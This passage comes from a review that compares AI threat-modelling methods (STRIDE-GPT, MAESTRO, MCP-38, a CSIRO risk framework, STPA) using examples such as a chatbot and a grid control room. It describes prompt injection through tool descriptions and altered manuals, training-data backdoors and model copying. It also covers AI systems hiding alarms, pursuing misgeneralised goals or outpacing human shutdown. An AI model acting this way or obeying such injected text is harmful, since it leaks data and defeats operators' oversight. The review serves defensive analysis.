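A different model, GPT-5.5, then judged the matches, searching all 124 rows for each of the 48 catalogued threats. Several rows together could count as a match. A match was "full" if the rows covered the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and the relevant conditions. It was "partial" if they covered the core failure and its effect but lacked some detail specific to the protocol.

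| Family of threats | Full | Partial | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what a mandate means | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Faking or misusing authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Subverting suppliers and sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or confusing transaction records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who is accountable | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

The 66.7% figure includes partial matches. Full matches alone come to 39.6%. Aviv and colleagues checked all 32 positive verdicts by hand and changed only one, from full to partial.

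They also checked whether STRIDE-GPT had found any threats missing from their own catalogue, but each of the tool's 124 rows matched at least one catalogue entry. Two outside annotators then checked whether any of the catalogue's 16 unmatched threats repeated others in it. They agreed on 15 and, after discussing the last one, accepted all 16 as separate, valid threats.

### What the 66.7% measures

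If $M$ is the set of threats in the catalogue and $S$ is the set that the STRIDE runs produced, the score is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|M|}$$

MAESTRO's coverage is 100% by definition, because $M$ is what the MAESTRO analysis produced. If the comparison had used a catalogue built with STRIDE, STRIDE would have scored 100% instead. So the 66.7% shows that the two methods overlap a good deal, but it can't by itself show which is better.

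The reverse check is more informative because MAESTRO could have failed it. Every row matched an entry in the catalogue, which is some evidence that the catalogue is thorough. But a broadly worded entry can match many rows, and neither check would reveal a threat that both methods missed. Both analyses also used the same account of the protocol's phases and security properties, which Aviv and colleagues acknowledge may have increased the agreement.

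The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the effort put into it. Researchers who studied the protocol in depth wrote the MAESTRO catalogue, while the STRIDE analysis came from five automated runs. The tool produced 24 rows for four of the five deployments, so the length may reflect its usual output more than the number of threats. It ran only once per deployment, so the variation between runs is unknown. A skilled team using STRIDE might have found many of the missing 16.

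STRIDE-GPT's true coverage may be higher than reported. Aviv and colleagues did not manually review the judge's "not found" verdicts, and the annotators compared those 16 threats with the rest of the catalogue, not with the 124 rows, so no later step would have caught a match the judge overlooked.

STRIDE-GPT did best on authority, where it found eight of nine threats, and worst on accountability, where it found three of seven. The accountability result is odd because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. Finding some of the missed threats may require close knowledge of how marketplaces and payment disputes work. There are too few threats to conclude much more.

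### Thirty-eight threats to one protocol

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogued 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. They first considered what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol. They then compared these candidate threats with existing lists, merged duplicates, and kept only those that someone had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted the remaining threats into five groups by the kind of countermeasure needed.

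The evidence requirement keeps speculation out of the catalogue, but it also excludes plausible attacks that nobody has tried yet, which threat modelling is meant to anticipate.

One of the 38 entries is the "rug pull". A company reviews a translation tool and connects it to the office assistant. Months later the supplier quietly changes the tool's description to instruct the model to attach a copy of each document. The protocol gives the company no built-in way to notice the change. Another entry, on excessive permissions, covers tools for summarising email that can also send or delete it without confirmation.

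Shen and colleagues found at least one STRIDE category for all 38 of their threats. Aviv and colleagues got 32 out of 48 because they asked a harder question, which was whether STRIDE would lead someone to think of each threat. For example, the rug pull is easy to classify as tampering once somebody has described it, but much harder to come up with from the word "tampering" alone.

The same ambiguity affects the comparison with OWASP. Shen and colleagues write that the rug pull and two other threats have no OWASP equivalent, but in their table they place all three under OWASP categories such as supply chain. Both positions are defensible, depending on how specific an equivalent has to be, so coverage figures mean little until the researchers settle that.

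They also compared the catalogue with five security tools. They say the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but the threats they list for each tool include only 10 different ones in total. None of the tools covered indirect prompt injection.

### A chatbot before and after

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used STRIDE-AI to identify threats to a test chatbot, and measured how often attacks succeeded before and after a repair. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails, which the assessment identified as a critical route of attack. The researchers then tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and about 80% of the attempts succeeded.

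They stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and placed retrieved text between markers labelling it as a user's email. The success rate fell to 15%, and the risk score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

This result tests only the defences. Testing the framework would have required another team to secure the same chatbot without it, or with a rival method. That team might well have chosen the same repairs, because prompt injection is the first entry on OWASP's list and putting markers around outside text is a familiar defence.

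The result is also weak evidence about the defences. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content, so the test measured what the model wrote, not what an agent with tools would have done. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't describe adapting the attacks to the new markers, which a real attacker could imitate. The success rate of direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, but both changes concern retrieved text, and it is unclear why they would stop a jailbreak typed by a user. The percentages must be rounded, because each category had 30 attempts and 85% of 30 is 25.5.

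### Why a longer list may not protect better

Aviv and colleagues sort their 48 threats into 13 groups and say the threats in each group share a fix. If so, a team that found one threat in each group and repaired it properly could be about as safe as a team that found all 48. The 16 threats that STRIDE-GPT missed matter mainly if they belong to groups in which it found nothing. The coverage figure doesn't show how many do, and it counts a minor threat as heavily as one of the eight high-risk ones.

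A team may also be unable to detect a threat it has named. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for their catalogued threats in AP2 software and tried it on 18 cases in their own test system. With everything switched on, it found 14. One of the four it missed was poisoned context, one of the eight high-risk threats, in a system with several cooperating agents.

A long list also needs sorting, and here the evidence is somewhat better. Aviv and colleagues scored each threat by averaging its CVSS score with a second score, out of ten, for features such as autonomy, memory and use of tools, then multiplying by 0.97 because the attacks were only demonstrations. For poisoned context this gives

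$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

which counts as high. Eight independent experts rated 25 of the threats between them, and their ratings led to the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. So different people can apply the scheme consistently. Whether the threats with high scores are the ones that later cause harm is a separate matter, which the exercise didn't test.

A list also doesn't show how the steps of an attack connect, whereas MITRE's diagrams of the OpenClaw incidents did. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) use a program to draw such diagrams. The analyst enters facts about a system, such as which agent reads outside email and which one can send messages, and rules about what each weakness lets an attacker do next. The program then draws every route that follows from them. Gandhi and colleagues applied this to an automated email responder, which is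 similar to the office assistant. A team could delete one fact, such as the permission to send messages, and see which routes disappear. This would help the team choose defences, but the program can find only routes made up of weaknesses that someone has entered.

None of these studies had human teams use different methods on the same system, and none measured whether a method led to fewer incidents later. A fair trial would randomly assign teams to methods and give them the same system and equal time. Each team would choose defences within a fixed budget, and testers who had not seen any team's threat list would then attack the defended systems. Counting real incidents over the following years would be more convincing, but serious incidents are rare, and companies that volunteer for an elaborate method are probably more careful to begin with.

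## Literature synthesis: a framework of five risk dynamics

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tried to organise AI risks by how one failure leads to another, which a list of threats leaves out. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organises existing research instead of reporting new experiments. The team, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied critical infrastructure, which includes services such as electricity, water, transport and healthcare whose failure would endanger the public or the economy.

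Engineers have long protected such services by assuming that components behave within known limits, that industrial networks stay separate from office networks, and that people have time to decide. Thapa and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI undermines these assumptions in ways that sorting threats by attack type, lifecycle stage or asset doesn't capture. They instead sort threats by *risk dynamics*, the recurring mechanisms by which AI changes security outcomes.

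### Five dimensions

The framework has five dimensions, each with one main question. Thapa and colleagues also distinguish risks that AI inherits from older technology, risks it intensifies, and new risks.

| Dimension | Question | Inherited | Intensified | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI, and where do these abilities come from? | Automated attack tools | Scale and speed of attacks | Agents that coordinate and use tools by themselves |
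| Infiltration pathways | Through which data, models and suppliers can compromise get in? | Poisoned training data, copied models | Reliance on a few suppliers, more ways to leak data | Retrieval sources, software linking models to tools, unapproved use of chatbots |
| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread to other systems? | Cascades between linked services | Many systems relying on one model | Links through software, spread at machine speed |
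| Control authority | After a compromise, who or what controls the outcome? | Over-reliance on automation, badly specified goals | Opaque and persuasive outputs | Delegated decisions that outpace human checks |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect failures, respond and recover? | Staff shortages, fragmented rules | Complex dependencies, secretive vendors | Incidents that involve prompts, retrieval sources and tool permissions |

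Capability emergence is largely about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. Thapa and colleagues describe four forms. AI lets less skilled people attempt attacks, makes attacks faster and more numerous, allows several agents to work together, and helps attackers apply methods from office networks to industrial equipment. They caution that a novice still needs access to the target and the judgement to tell whether an attack has worked, and that someone attacking a power station still needs to know how that station runs.

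They found stronger evidence for agents that assist human attackers than for agents that compromise infrastructure independently. But their search ended in January 2026, before AI companies disclosed that summer's break-ins during tests, so this finding may already be out of date. Defenders also benefit from AI, for instance in sorting alerts, but they have to meet standards for timing, false alarms and accountability that attackers can ignore.

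An infiltration pathway is a route by which compromise enters an AI system through its data, models, retrieval sources or suppliers. Thapa and colleagues list five:

- Someone plants examples in the training data that create a back door. The model passes its tests because the back door opens only under conditions that the tests don't include.
- A model memorises sensitive material, such as a description of the grid's layout, and repeats it to people who shouldn't see it.
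- A supplier's model, software library or update contains something harmful. An AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI product, would help an operator trace it, but the tools for producing such lists are immature.
- Employees use AI tools that nobody has approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. An engineer might paste a fault log into a public chatbot, so that operational data leaves the company and no record remains.
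- An attacker copies a model by querying it many times, then practises on the copy.

Thapa and colleagues describe these pathways as operating before a system goes into use. Their own list doesn't quite fit that description, because employees can start using shadow AI at any time and the contents of a retrieval source keep changing. A team should therefore ask about infiltration throughout the system's life.

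### How failures spread, and the problem of shared models

Propagation is the spread of a compromise or failure from one system to others. In one chain that Thapa and colleagues describe, a manipulated demand forecast leads a grid operator to run the wrong power stations, protective relays disconnect overloaded lines, and the outage spreads. Software links can speed up this spread, leaving operators less time to investigate. Protective systems can also make it worse. For example, one AI controller might cut demand to steady the voltage, and a neighbouring controller might treat the change as a new disturbance and react to it.

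Systems can also fail together without affecting one another. Common-mode exposure is the chance that they do so because they depend on the same model, data or supplier. Two grid companies with unconnected networks could install the same faulty model update and get the same bad advice on the same day. Separating networks, a standard defence against cascades, would not prevent this.

Shared models weaken backups for the same reason. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Suppose a second agent checks the first one's recommendations, and each misses a certain kind of error with probability $p$. The chance that both miss it is

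$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each agent misses 5% of such errors, independent agents would both miss only 0.25%. At a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many.

Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which failed in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

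One likely reason is that developers often train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, its "teacher". *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a given share of a group of models. Fewer attacks were needed after the models had trained on the same teacher's outputs, although the size of the drop varied a good deal. An operator that buys models from several suppliers may therefore have less variety than it thinks.

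*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated financial markets. When agents built on language models traded on misleading information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times the baseline, because the agents failed at the same time. Using models from more providers did not address the main cause.

There is also a case for sharing models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms merely by analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. They doubt, for instance, that using one algorithm throughout a field such as hiring makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Their argument is more about social decisions than security, but shared models have security advantages too. A supplier can fix a flaw for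 all its customers at once, and an operator with one model has fewer suppliers to vet. Whether these advantages outweigh the risk depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are than scattered ones. For a power grid they are probably much worse, because operators rely on their neighbours for help in an emergency.

An operator that wants an independent check on a language model should consider a different kind of tool, such as a conventional grid simulator, rather than another language model. The simulator can also be wrong, but likely for different reasons.

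### Control and response

Control authority is the practical ability to decide or stop what a system does, as distinct from the formal right to do so. An operator may have the right to overrule an AI system but be unable to do so in time. Thapa and colleagues describe four ways of losing this ability. The examples here are illustrative.

- Automation bias: people rely too heavily on a system's output and miss its errors.
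- Alignment failure: the system meets its stated objective in a way that nobody wanted. Told to reduce the number of alarms, it hides real ones.
- Goal misgeneralisation: the system has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar conditions. It has learned to keep costs down, which does no harm in normal weather but leaves too little reserve in an ice storm.
- The speed-oversight gap: the system acts before anyone can check or approve the action.

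They regard only the speed gap as qualitatively new. The others are older problems that become harder to manage when a system's outputs are persuasive and its reasoning is difficult to inspect.

Asking who has control is also useful when there is no clear attacker. For example, a team can ask who was able to stop the Mythos 5 run even if it hasn't determined what the model was trying to do.

Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure or attack. The four categories here are gaps in staff skills, immature tools, laws and internal rules that lag behind the technology, and an arms race in which attackers can adopt AI without going through procurement. Thapa and colleagues see response capacity as a form of prevention as well. A company can't easily keep out a compromised AI tool if it has no list of the tools it uses, and it already lacks some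 control over a system if it hasn't decided who may shut it down.

### From 250 records to 21 categories

Thapa and colleagues searched academic databases, major conferences, and government and company reports for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, and followed up references. They screened 250 records by title, abstract and conclusion, then kept 226 after checking the full texts. Their account begins with the 250, so it isn't clear how many search results they had already excluded.

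They broke each dimension's main question into ten narrower ones, which they call probes. One probe on control, for example, is how far operators can correct or override an AI system during an incident. The team recorded which of the 50 probes each source addressed, and one source could address several.

They then merged probes that shared a focus, drew repeatedly on the same evidence or were hard to separate in practice. This left 21 categories, five for infiltration pathways and four for each of the other dimensions. Three probes, on suppliers' models, compromised software libraries and poor version tracking, became one category. Shadow AI kept its own category because it raises distinct governance problems.

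Of the 226 sources, 157 dealt with capability emergence, 65 with infiltration pathways, 23 with cross-system propagation, 40 with control authority and 35 with response capacity. These counts add up to 320 because some sources dealt with more than one dimension; the average was about 1.4 per source.

The counts measure what people have published. Thapa and colleagues say explicitly that the counts don't show how often incidents occur or which dimension matters most. Studying whether a model can write a phishing email is relatively easy, since a researcher needs little more than the model. To study how a failure spreads from a power company to a water company, a researcher would need access to both, or a very elaborate simulation. The search also required a term such as "large language models" or "agentic AI", so it would have missed most older research on blackouts. A company would therefore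 have no good reason to divide its security budget in proportion to the counts, which would mean spending almost seven times as much on attackers' new abilities as on propagation.

### An altered manual in a grid control room

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the framework with a company that runs an electricity transmission grid and gives its control room an AI assistant from an outside vendor. The assistant helps sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories.

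Real grid operators are trying similar tools. California's grid operator began piloting one for outage management in 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developer trained the tool on past outages and operating procedures. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the operator's premises.

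The hypothetical attack could go as follows:

1. An attacker alters a manual that the assistant retrieves.
2. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe.
3. The operator is tired, short of time and missing some information. The advice looks like normal procedure, so the operator accepts it.
4. The action changes protection settings or assumptions about supply, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems.
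5. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

Classified by attack type, this event is a mixture of prompt injection, data poisoning, supply chain compromise, model misuse and deception of an operator. A team using those labels might screen retrieved text, vet the vendor and warn operators about manipulation. Classified by lifecycle stage, the event involves data integrity before deployment, the assistant's integration with other systems, and monitoring after deployment. A team working from these stages might verify manuals before loading them, restrict the assistant's access at installation and watch for strange recommendations.

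Thapa and colleagues consider both sets of labels useful but argue that neither explains how one altered document becomes a problem for a whole grid. The next table applies the five dimensions and lists safeguards that build on the ones they suggest.

| Dimension | In this event | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI may help the attacker write a convincing false procedure | Test the assistant with convincing forgeries as well as crude ones |
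| Infiltration pathways | The altered manual enters through a trusted source | Record where each document came from and who changed it |
| Cross-system propagation | Other tools reuse the bad information, and neighbours come under stress | Map everything that depends on the assistant's output |
| Control authority | The operator may refuse the advice but lacks the time or information to judge it | Limit the assistant to advice, show its sources, and check risky actions with a grid simulation |
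| Response capacity | The vendor and the grid company each expect the other to investigate | Agree in advance who investigates, and practise working without the assistant |

The safeguards for propagation, control and response would still help if there were no attacker. If the manual were just ten years out of date, screening for hidden instructions would find nothing, but the simulation could show that the switching action was unsafe.

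A team could also have found most of these safeguards without the framework. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, had already recommended listing AI components and whatever relies on them, keeping a person in the loop, preparing to fall back on manual operation and adding AI failures to incident plans. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. Thapa and colleagues, who cite this guidance, mainly add a reason to combine the safeguards, which is that each one interrupts the event at a different point.

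Some of these safeguards are already practical. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) presents a control-room assistant that can't carry out consequential actions without an operator's approval. Its limits held throughout tests on a simulation of the Greek grid.

### Questions for each stage of a system's life

Project teams usually work in stages, so they may find the framework easier to use in that form. The following table applies it by stage, with some questions based on CISA's guidance. Thapa and colleagues don't assign the dimensions to stages, and they stress that the five are not "a linear incident sequence". Several can apply at once, and an incident may make a team revisit questions about data that it thought it had answered.

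| Stage | Questions about the grid assistant | Dimensions most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Would an established tool without AI do the job? What could an attacker do with this assistant that they can't do now? Which actions must it never take? | Capability emergence, control authority |
| Data and training | Who can change the manuals? Will the vendor train on our operational data? Did this model learn from the same teacher as our other models? | Infiltration pathways, cross-system propagation |
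| Integration | Which tools and neighbouring companies will reuse its output? Does it need a permanent connection to the industrial network? Can we turn off its AI features? | Cross-system propagation, control authority |
| Operation | Do operators have enough time and information to reject its advice? Has an update changed how it behaves? Are employees using unapproved tools instead? | Control authority, infiltration pathways |
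| Incident | Who can shut it down at three in the morning? Can the control room manage without it? Which other operators use the same model and need a warning? | Response capacity, cross-system propagation |
| Retirement | Does anything still depend on it? Do its passwords still work? Who keeps the logs? Can employees still do its job by hand? | Response capacity, infiltration pathways |

CISA's list of stages ends with operation and maintenance. Retirement should have its own row because a disused assistant may still have network access while nobody is monitoring the assistant. Thapa and colleagues also want operators to keep a trustworthy record of AI components until those components are retired.

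### Judging a defence by whether it works in a control room

A defence that performs well in a research paper may be unusable in practice. Researchers tend to assume they can repeat experiments offline and inspect the model. Infrastructure operators run their systems continuously, have few opportunities for testing, depend on old equipment and often get little information from vendors about what a product contains. False alarms are also expensive because they can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. A defence that needs full access to the model or frequent retraining may therefore never be installed.

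From these constraints, Thapa and colleagues derive five assurance criteria for deciding whether a defence is likely to be useful.

The most distinctive is *detection-to-containment time*, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to confirmation that it has been bounded. Despite the name, the clock starts when the unsafe behaviour does, whether or not anyone has noticed. If the steps follow one another, the total is

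$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{validate}} + t_{\text{interpret}} + t_{\text{escalate}} + t_{\text{approve}} + t_{\text{contain}} + t_{\text{confirm}}$$

Suppose a monitor notices bad advice from the grid assistant after 10 seconds. An operator takes 4 minutes to check that the alert is real and 5 to work out what it means, then spends 10 minutes reaching a supervisor, who takes 5 to approve a shutdown. The shutdown takes 2 minutes and confirming that it worked takes 4. The total is just over 30 minutes. A monitor twice as fast would save 5 seconds, while letting the operator on duty shut down the assistant would save 15 minutes. Studies that report only a detector's speed or accuracy leave out the delays after detection.

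Thapa and colleagues don't set a target for $T$, but it makes sense to compare it with how long the harm takes to become difficult to reverse. One source in their review discusses infrastructure that has to respond in less than 500 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each action. Operators of such systems have to set the limits beforehand and let ordinary software enforce them.

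*Explainability* matters because the operator must decide whether to trust the advice, override it or fall back on another method. To decide, the operator needs to know where the advice came from, how uncertain it is, which limits it might violate and what the alternatives are. A description of which words influenced the model won't help much with that decision.

For *adversarial robustness*, Thapa and colleagues want evidence that a system stays acceptably safe when several problems occur together, but researchers usually test one kind of attack at a time. The altered manual did harm partly because the operator was also under pressure, which a test of the model alone would miss.

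*Supply-chain risk mitigation* requires operators to know where their components came from and be able to return quickly to an earlier version. Thapa and colleagues caution that a signature or a list of components shows only a component's origin and integrity. A properly signed model can still give dangerous advice, so operators need to test its behaviour too.

Finally, *incident response* should allow for isolating and preserving prompts, retrieval sources, tool permissions and the model itself. If the grid company restored the assistant's server from a backup without examining the manuals, it might delete the evidence and leave the altered document in place.

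### How much weight the framework can bear

Thapa and colleagues chose the five dimensions before they coded the literature. They accepted a source only if it was relevant to at least one of the 50 probes, so a paper about a sixth mechanism might not have qualified. Finding material for every dimension therefore doesn't show that these are the right five. They acknowledge this bias and respond by publishing the probes and merging steps, which they invite others to revise. This makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. A better check would be to give the same sources to people who haven't seen the framework and ask them to group the mechanisms.

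Another team might also have merged the probes differently. The question about capability emergence covers defenders as well as attackers, but all four categories describe attackers, because Thapa and colleagues put the probe about new defences in the category on scale and speed. They put the probe about who actually exercises control under automation bias, although people can lose control for many other reasons. They accept that the coding involved judgement and ask readers to treat the result as a transparent synthesis rather than a statistical analysis, but they report no measure of agreement between coders. Their reference list has 70 entries, so readers can't check from the paper how they coded most of the 226 sources.

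The evidence is thinnest on propagation, which conventional threat models also tend to neglect. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could spread failures faster than operators can respond, but they cite only *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025), which argues that a certain kind of military AI could become a catastrophic threat. That argument is a reason for concern, but it does not measure how failures spread. The contrast with slow physical failures is also too simple, since protective relays already disconnect power lines within a fraction of a second. Thapa and colleagues reply that cascades involving AI are difficult to observe and could have severe consequences. Both points justify including propagation in the framework, but the likelihood of such cascades remains unknown. Laboratory tests can measure how failures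 spread between connected AI agents, but they fall far short of measuring spread between organisations such as a power company and a hospital.

The framework also lacks a field trial. The grid example is hypothetical, and Thapa and colleagues did not compare teams that used the five dimensions with teams that used a lifecycle checklist or STRIDE. They call for more realistic test environments, with old equipment, limited time to intervene and vendor-controlled products. Such environments could test the framework as well as the defences.

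The framework also has no scoring rule, so a team that answers every question may end up with dozens of concerns and no way to rank them. Thapa and colleagues present the assurance criteria as analytical requirements, not a complete compliance framework, and give no thresholds. A numerical score based on such uneven evidence could easily mislead, but teams still have to set priorities. They could start with failures that would be hard to reverse and that nobody currently has the authority to stop.

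It is uncertain how well the framework would work outside infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues used some sources from other safety-critical fields, but their conclusions are about infrastructure. Several of the questions apply easily to the office assistant. Its owners should know who can place text in front of the model, who can stop an outgoing message and who would notice a problem on a Saturday. Propagation matters if a vendor sells the same assistant to thousands of companies, because a single flaw could expose all their contracts at once, even though a leak at one company doesn't itself harm the others. No customer can see that risk, so the vendor has to include it in its threat model.

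## Hazard analysis: modelling who controls the system

Safety engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out who can decide or stop what a system does. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody or something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for people who build aircraft, power plants and other systems that combine machinery, software and human operators. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, summarises it in its training material.

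Many older methods look for parts that could break, so they can miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the sensors and software behaved as designed. Sensors on the craft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

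### From losses to a diagram

A grid company could apply STPA's four steps to a control room where an AI assistant recommends a switching action and an operator approves it. Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a city. When the operator disconnects one, the other takes over its load.

The team begins by listing *losses*, the outcomes that the people affected can't accept, such as a blackout, an injury or wrecked equipment. It then identifies *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is a line carrying more power than it safely can. Hot weather is not a hazard, because the company can't prevent it. A faulty sensor isn't one either, because it is only a possible cause, and naming causes this early would narrow the search. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: no line may carry more power than it safely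 can, and if one does, the control room must notice and reduce the load.

In the second step, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The table lists the diagram's main arrows.

| From | To | What passes between them | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Operator | Procedures and shift rosters | Control |
| Operator | Switches on the lines | Orders to connect or disconnect a line | Control |
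| Operator | Assistant | Requests, and the order to turn it off | Control |
| Sensors on the lines | Operator and assistant | Load readings | Feedback |
| Assistant | Operator | Recommendations | Feedback |
| Manuals | Assistant | Safe limits and procedures | Other information |

Control follows authority in these diagrams, so the assistant's recommendation counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow shows only that someone can send an order, not that anyone will obey it. Each controller also has a *process model*, its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. The operator's includes a belief about how much more load line B can take.

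### Four ways an order can be unsafe

The third step is to ask when each order would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action*. For the order to disconnect line A, these are as follows.

| Kind | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Not given | Line A is overheating and B has spare capacity, but the operator leaves A connected |
| Given when harmful | The operator disconnects A while B is close to its limit, so B takes on A's load and overheats |
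| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator disconnects A before starting the city's reserve power station, so B is overloaded until the station is running |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator reconnects A before it has cooled, or leaves it disconnected into the evening peak, when B can't carry the whole load |

The last kind applies only to actions with a duration. If the team treats disconnecting and reconnecting as two separate orders, the same problems appear as a reconnection that comes too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth way for an order to be unsafe. A team can still overlook a situation in which one of the four would occur.

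Each entry has to state the actual condition that makes the order unsafe, such as "The operator disconnects A while B is close to its limit." Writing instead that the operator disconnects A "in the mistaken belief that B has spare capacity" would assume a cause too early. The team keeps an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work.

### One hazard, several causes

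In the fourth step, the team works backwards to find out why someone might give the unsafe order. The operator could disconnect A while B is close to its limit in any of these cases:

- An attacker has altered the manual to raise B's safe limit, so the assistant reports spare capacity that B doesn't have.
- A communications link failed ten minutes ago. The operator's screen and the assistant still show B's load from before demand rose.
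- The manual and the reading are correct and the assistant displays a warning, but the operator is at the end of a night shift and approves the action without reading it.
- Every part is working. The manual gives a limit for mild weather, but this is a very hot afternoon, when the line can safely carry less.

Only the altered manual involves an attacker, but the city faces the same blackout in all four cases. A check just before switching could prevent the blackout in each case. Ordinary software would compare a fresh reading with a limit from a source other than the manual, adjust for the temperature, and refuse to proceed if the reading was too old.

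The team also looks for cases where the operator gives the right order but it has no effect, for instance because a switch jams.

To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask at each point of the analysis whether an adversary could cause the same problem, for example by blocking the load readings. The team can answer this without knowing what the attacker wants, but the answer shows only where an attacker could interfere. A technique catalogue is more helpful for working out how. Unlike hot weather, an attacker may also study the safeguards and adapt, so a team that expects attackers has to test its safeguards more severely.

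### Two studies of loss of control

In writing about AI, "loss of control" can mean anything from a powerful system escaping a laboratory to a society slowly becoming dependent on systems it can't correct. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to give these concerns a common structure. It models a very simple arrangement, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and covers only the period when the system is in use. It examines each part of the control loop: how the supervisors decide, what they believe about the AI, how the AI system behaves, and how orders and readings travel between the supervisors and the system.

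The result is a table of about two dozen ways to lose control. For example, supervisors may know they should shut a system down but be unwilling to because their organisation depends on it. They may relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, though that may have been luck. They may underestimate the AI's abilities, or overestimate them and assign it work it can't handle. The AI may also pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues left malicious people out of the study, so none of these routes requires human malice.

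Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags planned bombings. The hazard is a bomb threat that nobody identifies. In one scenario, the agency decides to change what the agent looks for, but testing and approval take so long that the agency misses threats. In another, staff miscalculate the agent's error rate and so make the wrong correction. Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its rows fitted the case. This is only weak evidence that the table helps, because the same team wrote the table and the example, and nobody analysed the example without the table.

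*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that develops advanced AI and whose engineers use an AI coding agent. It treats control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic example based on public documents, so the paper identifies hazards that such a company could have but does not confirm that any real company has them.

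Their diagram has three controllers above the company's code: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent takes orders from the other two but also controls the code. They derived a table of unsafe actions from six losses and eight hazards. In one of these actions, the safety team is right to order the agent to stop, but does so only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have reached them late.

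Carlucci and colleagues also applied two related methods to the same company. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used to find gaps in a plan for controlling a system. For the plan, they used AI companies' published safety policies and the relevant laws. These documents name someone who can temporarily expand a model's use before a full audit, but no counterpart who can restrict it. A company may well have such a person without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't check.

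The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for finding harm that arises from ordinary variation when nothing has failed. For instance, a company might keep granting exceptions to its access rules while the agent produces more and more code for the same number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they reduce the margin of safety. Switching to a new model can also reduce it suddenly, because the company set its safeguards to suit the old one.

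The three methods found different kinds of problems, so combining them makes sense. Carlucci and colleagues suggest starting with STECA and ending with FRAM, but they ran the three in parallel and have not tested that order.

### Comparisons with older methods

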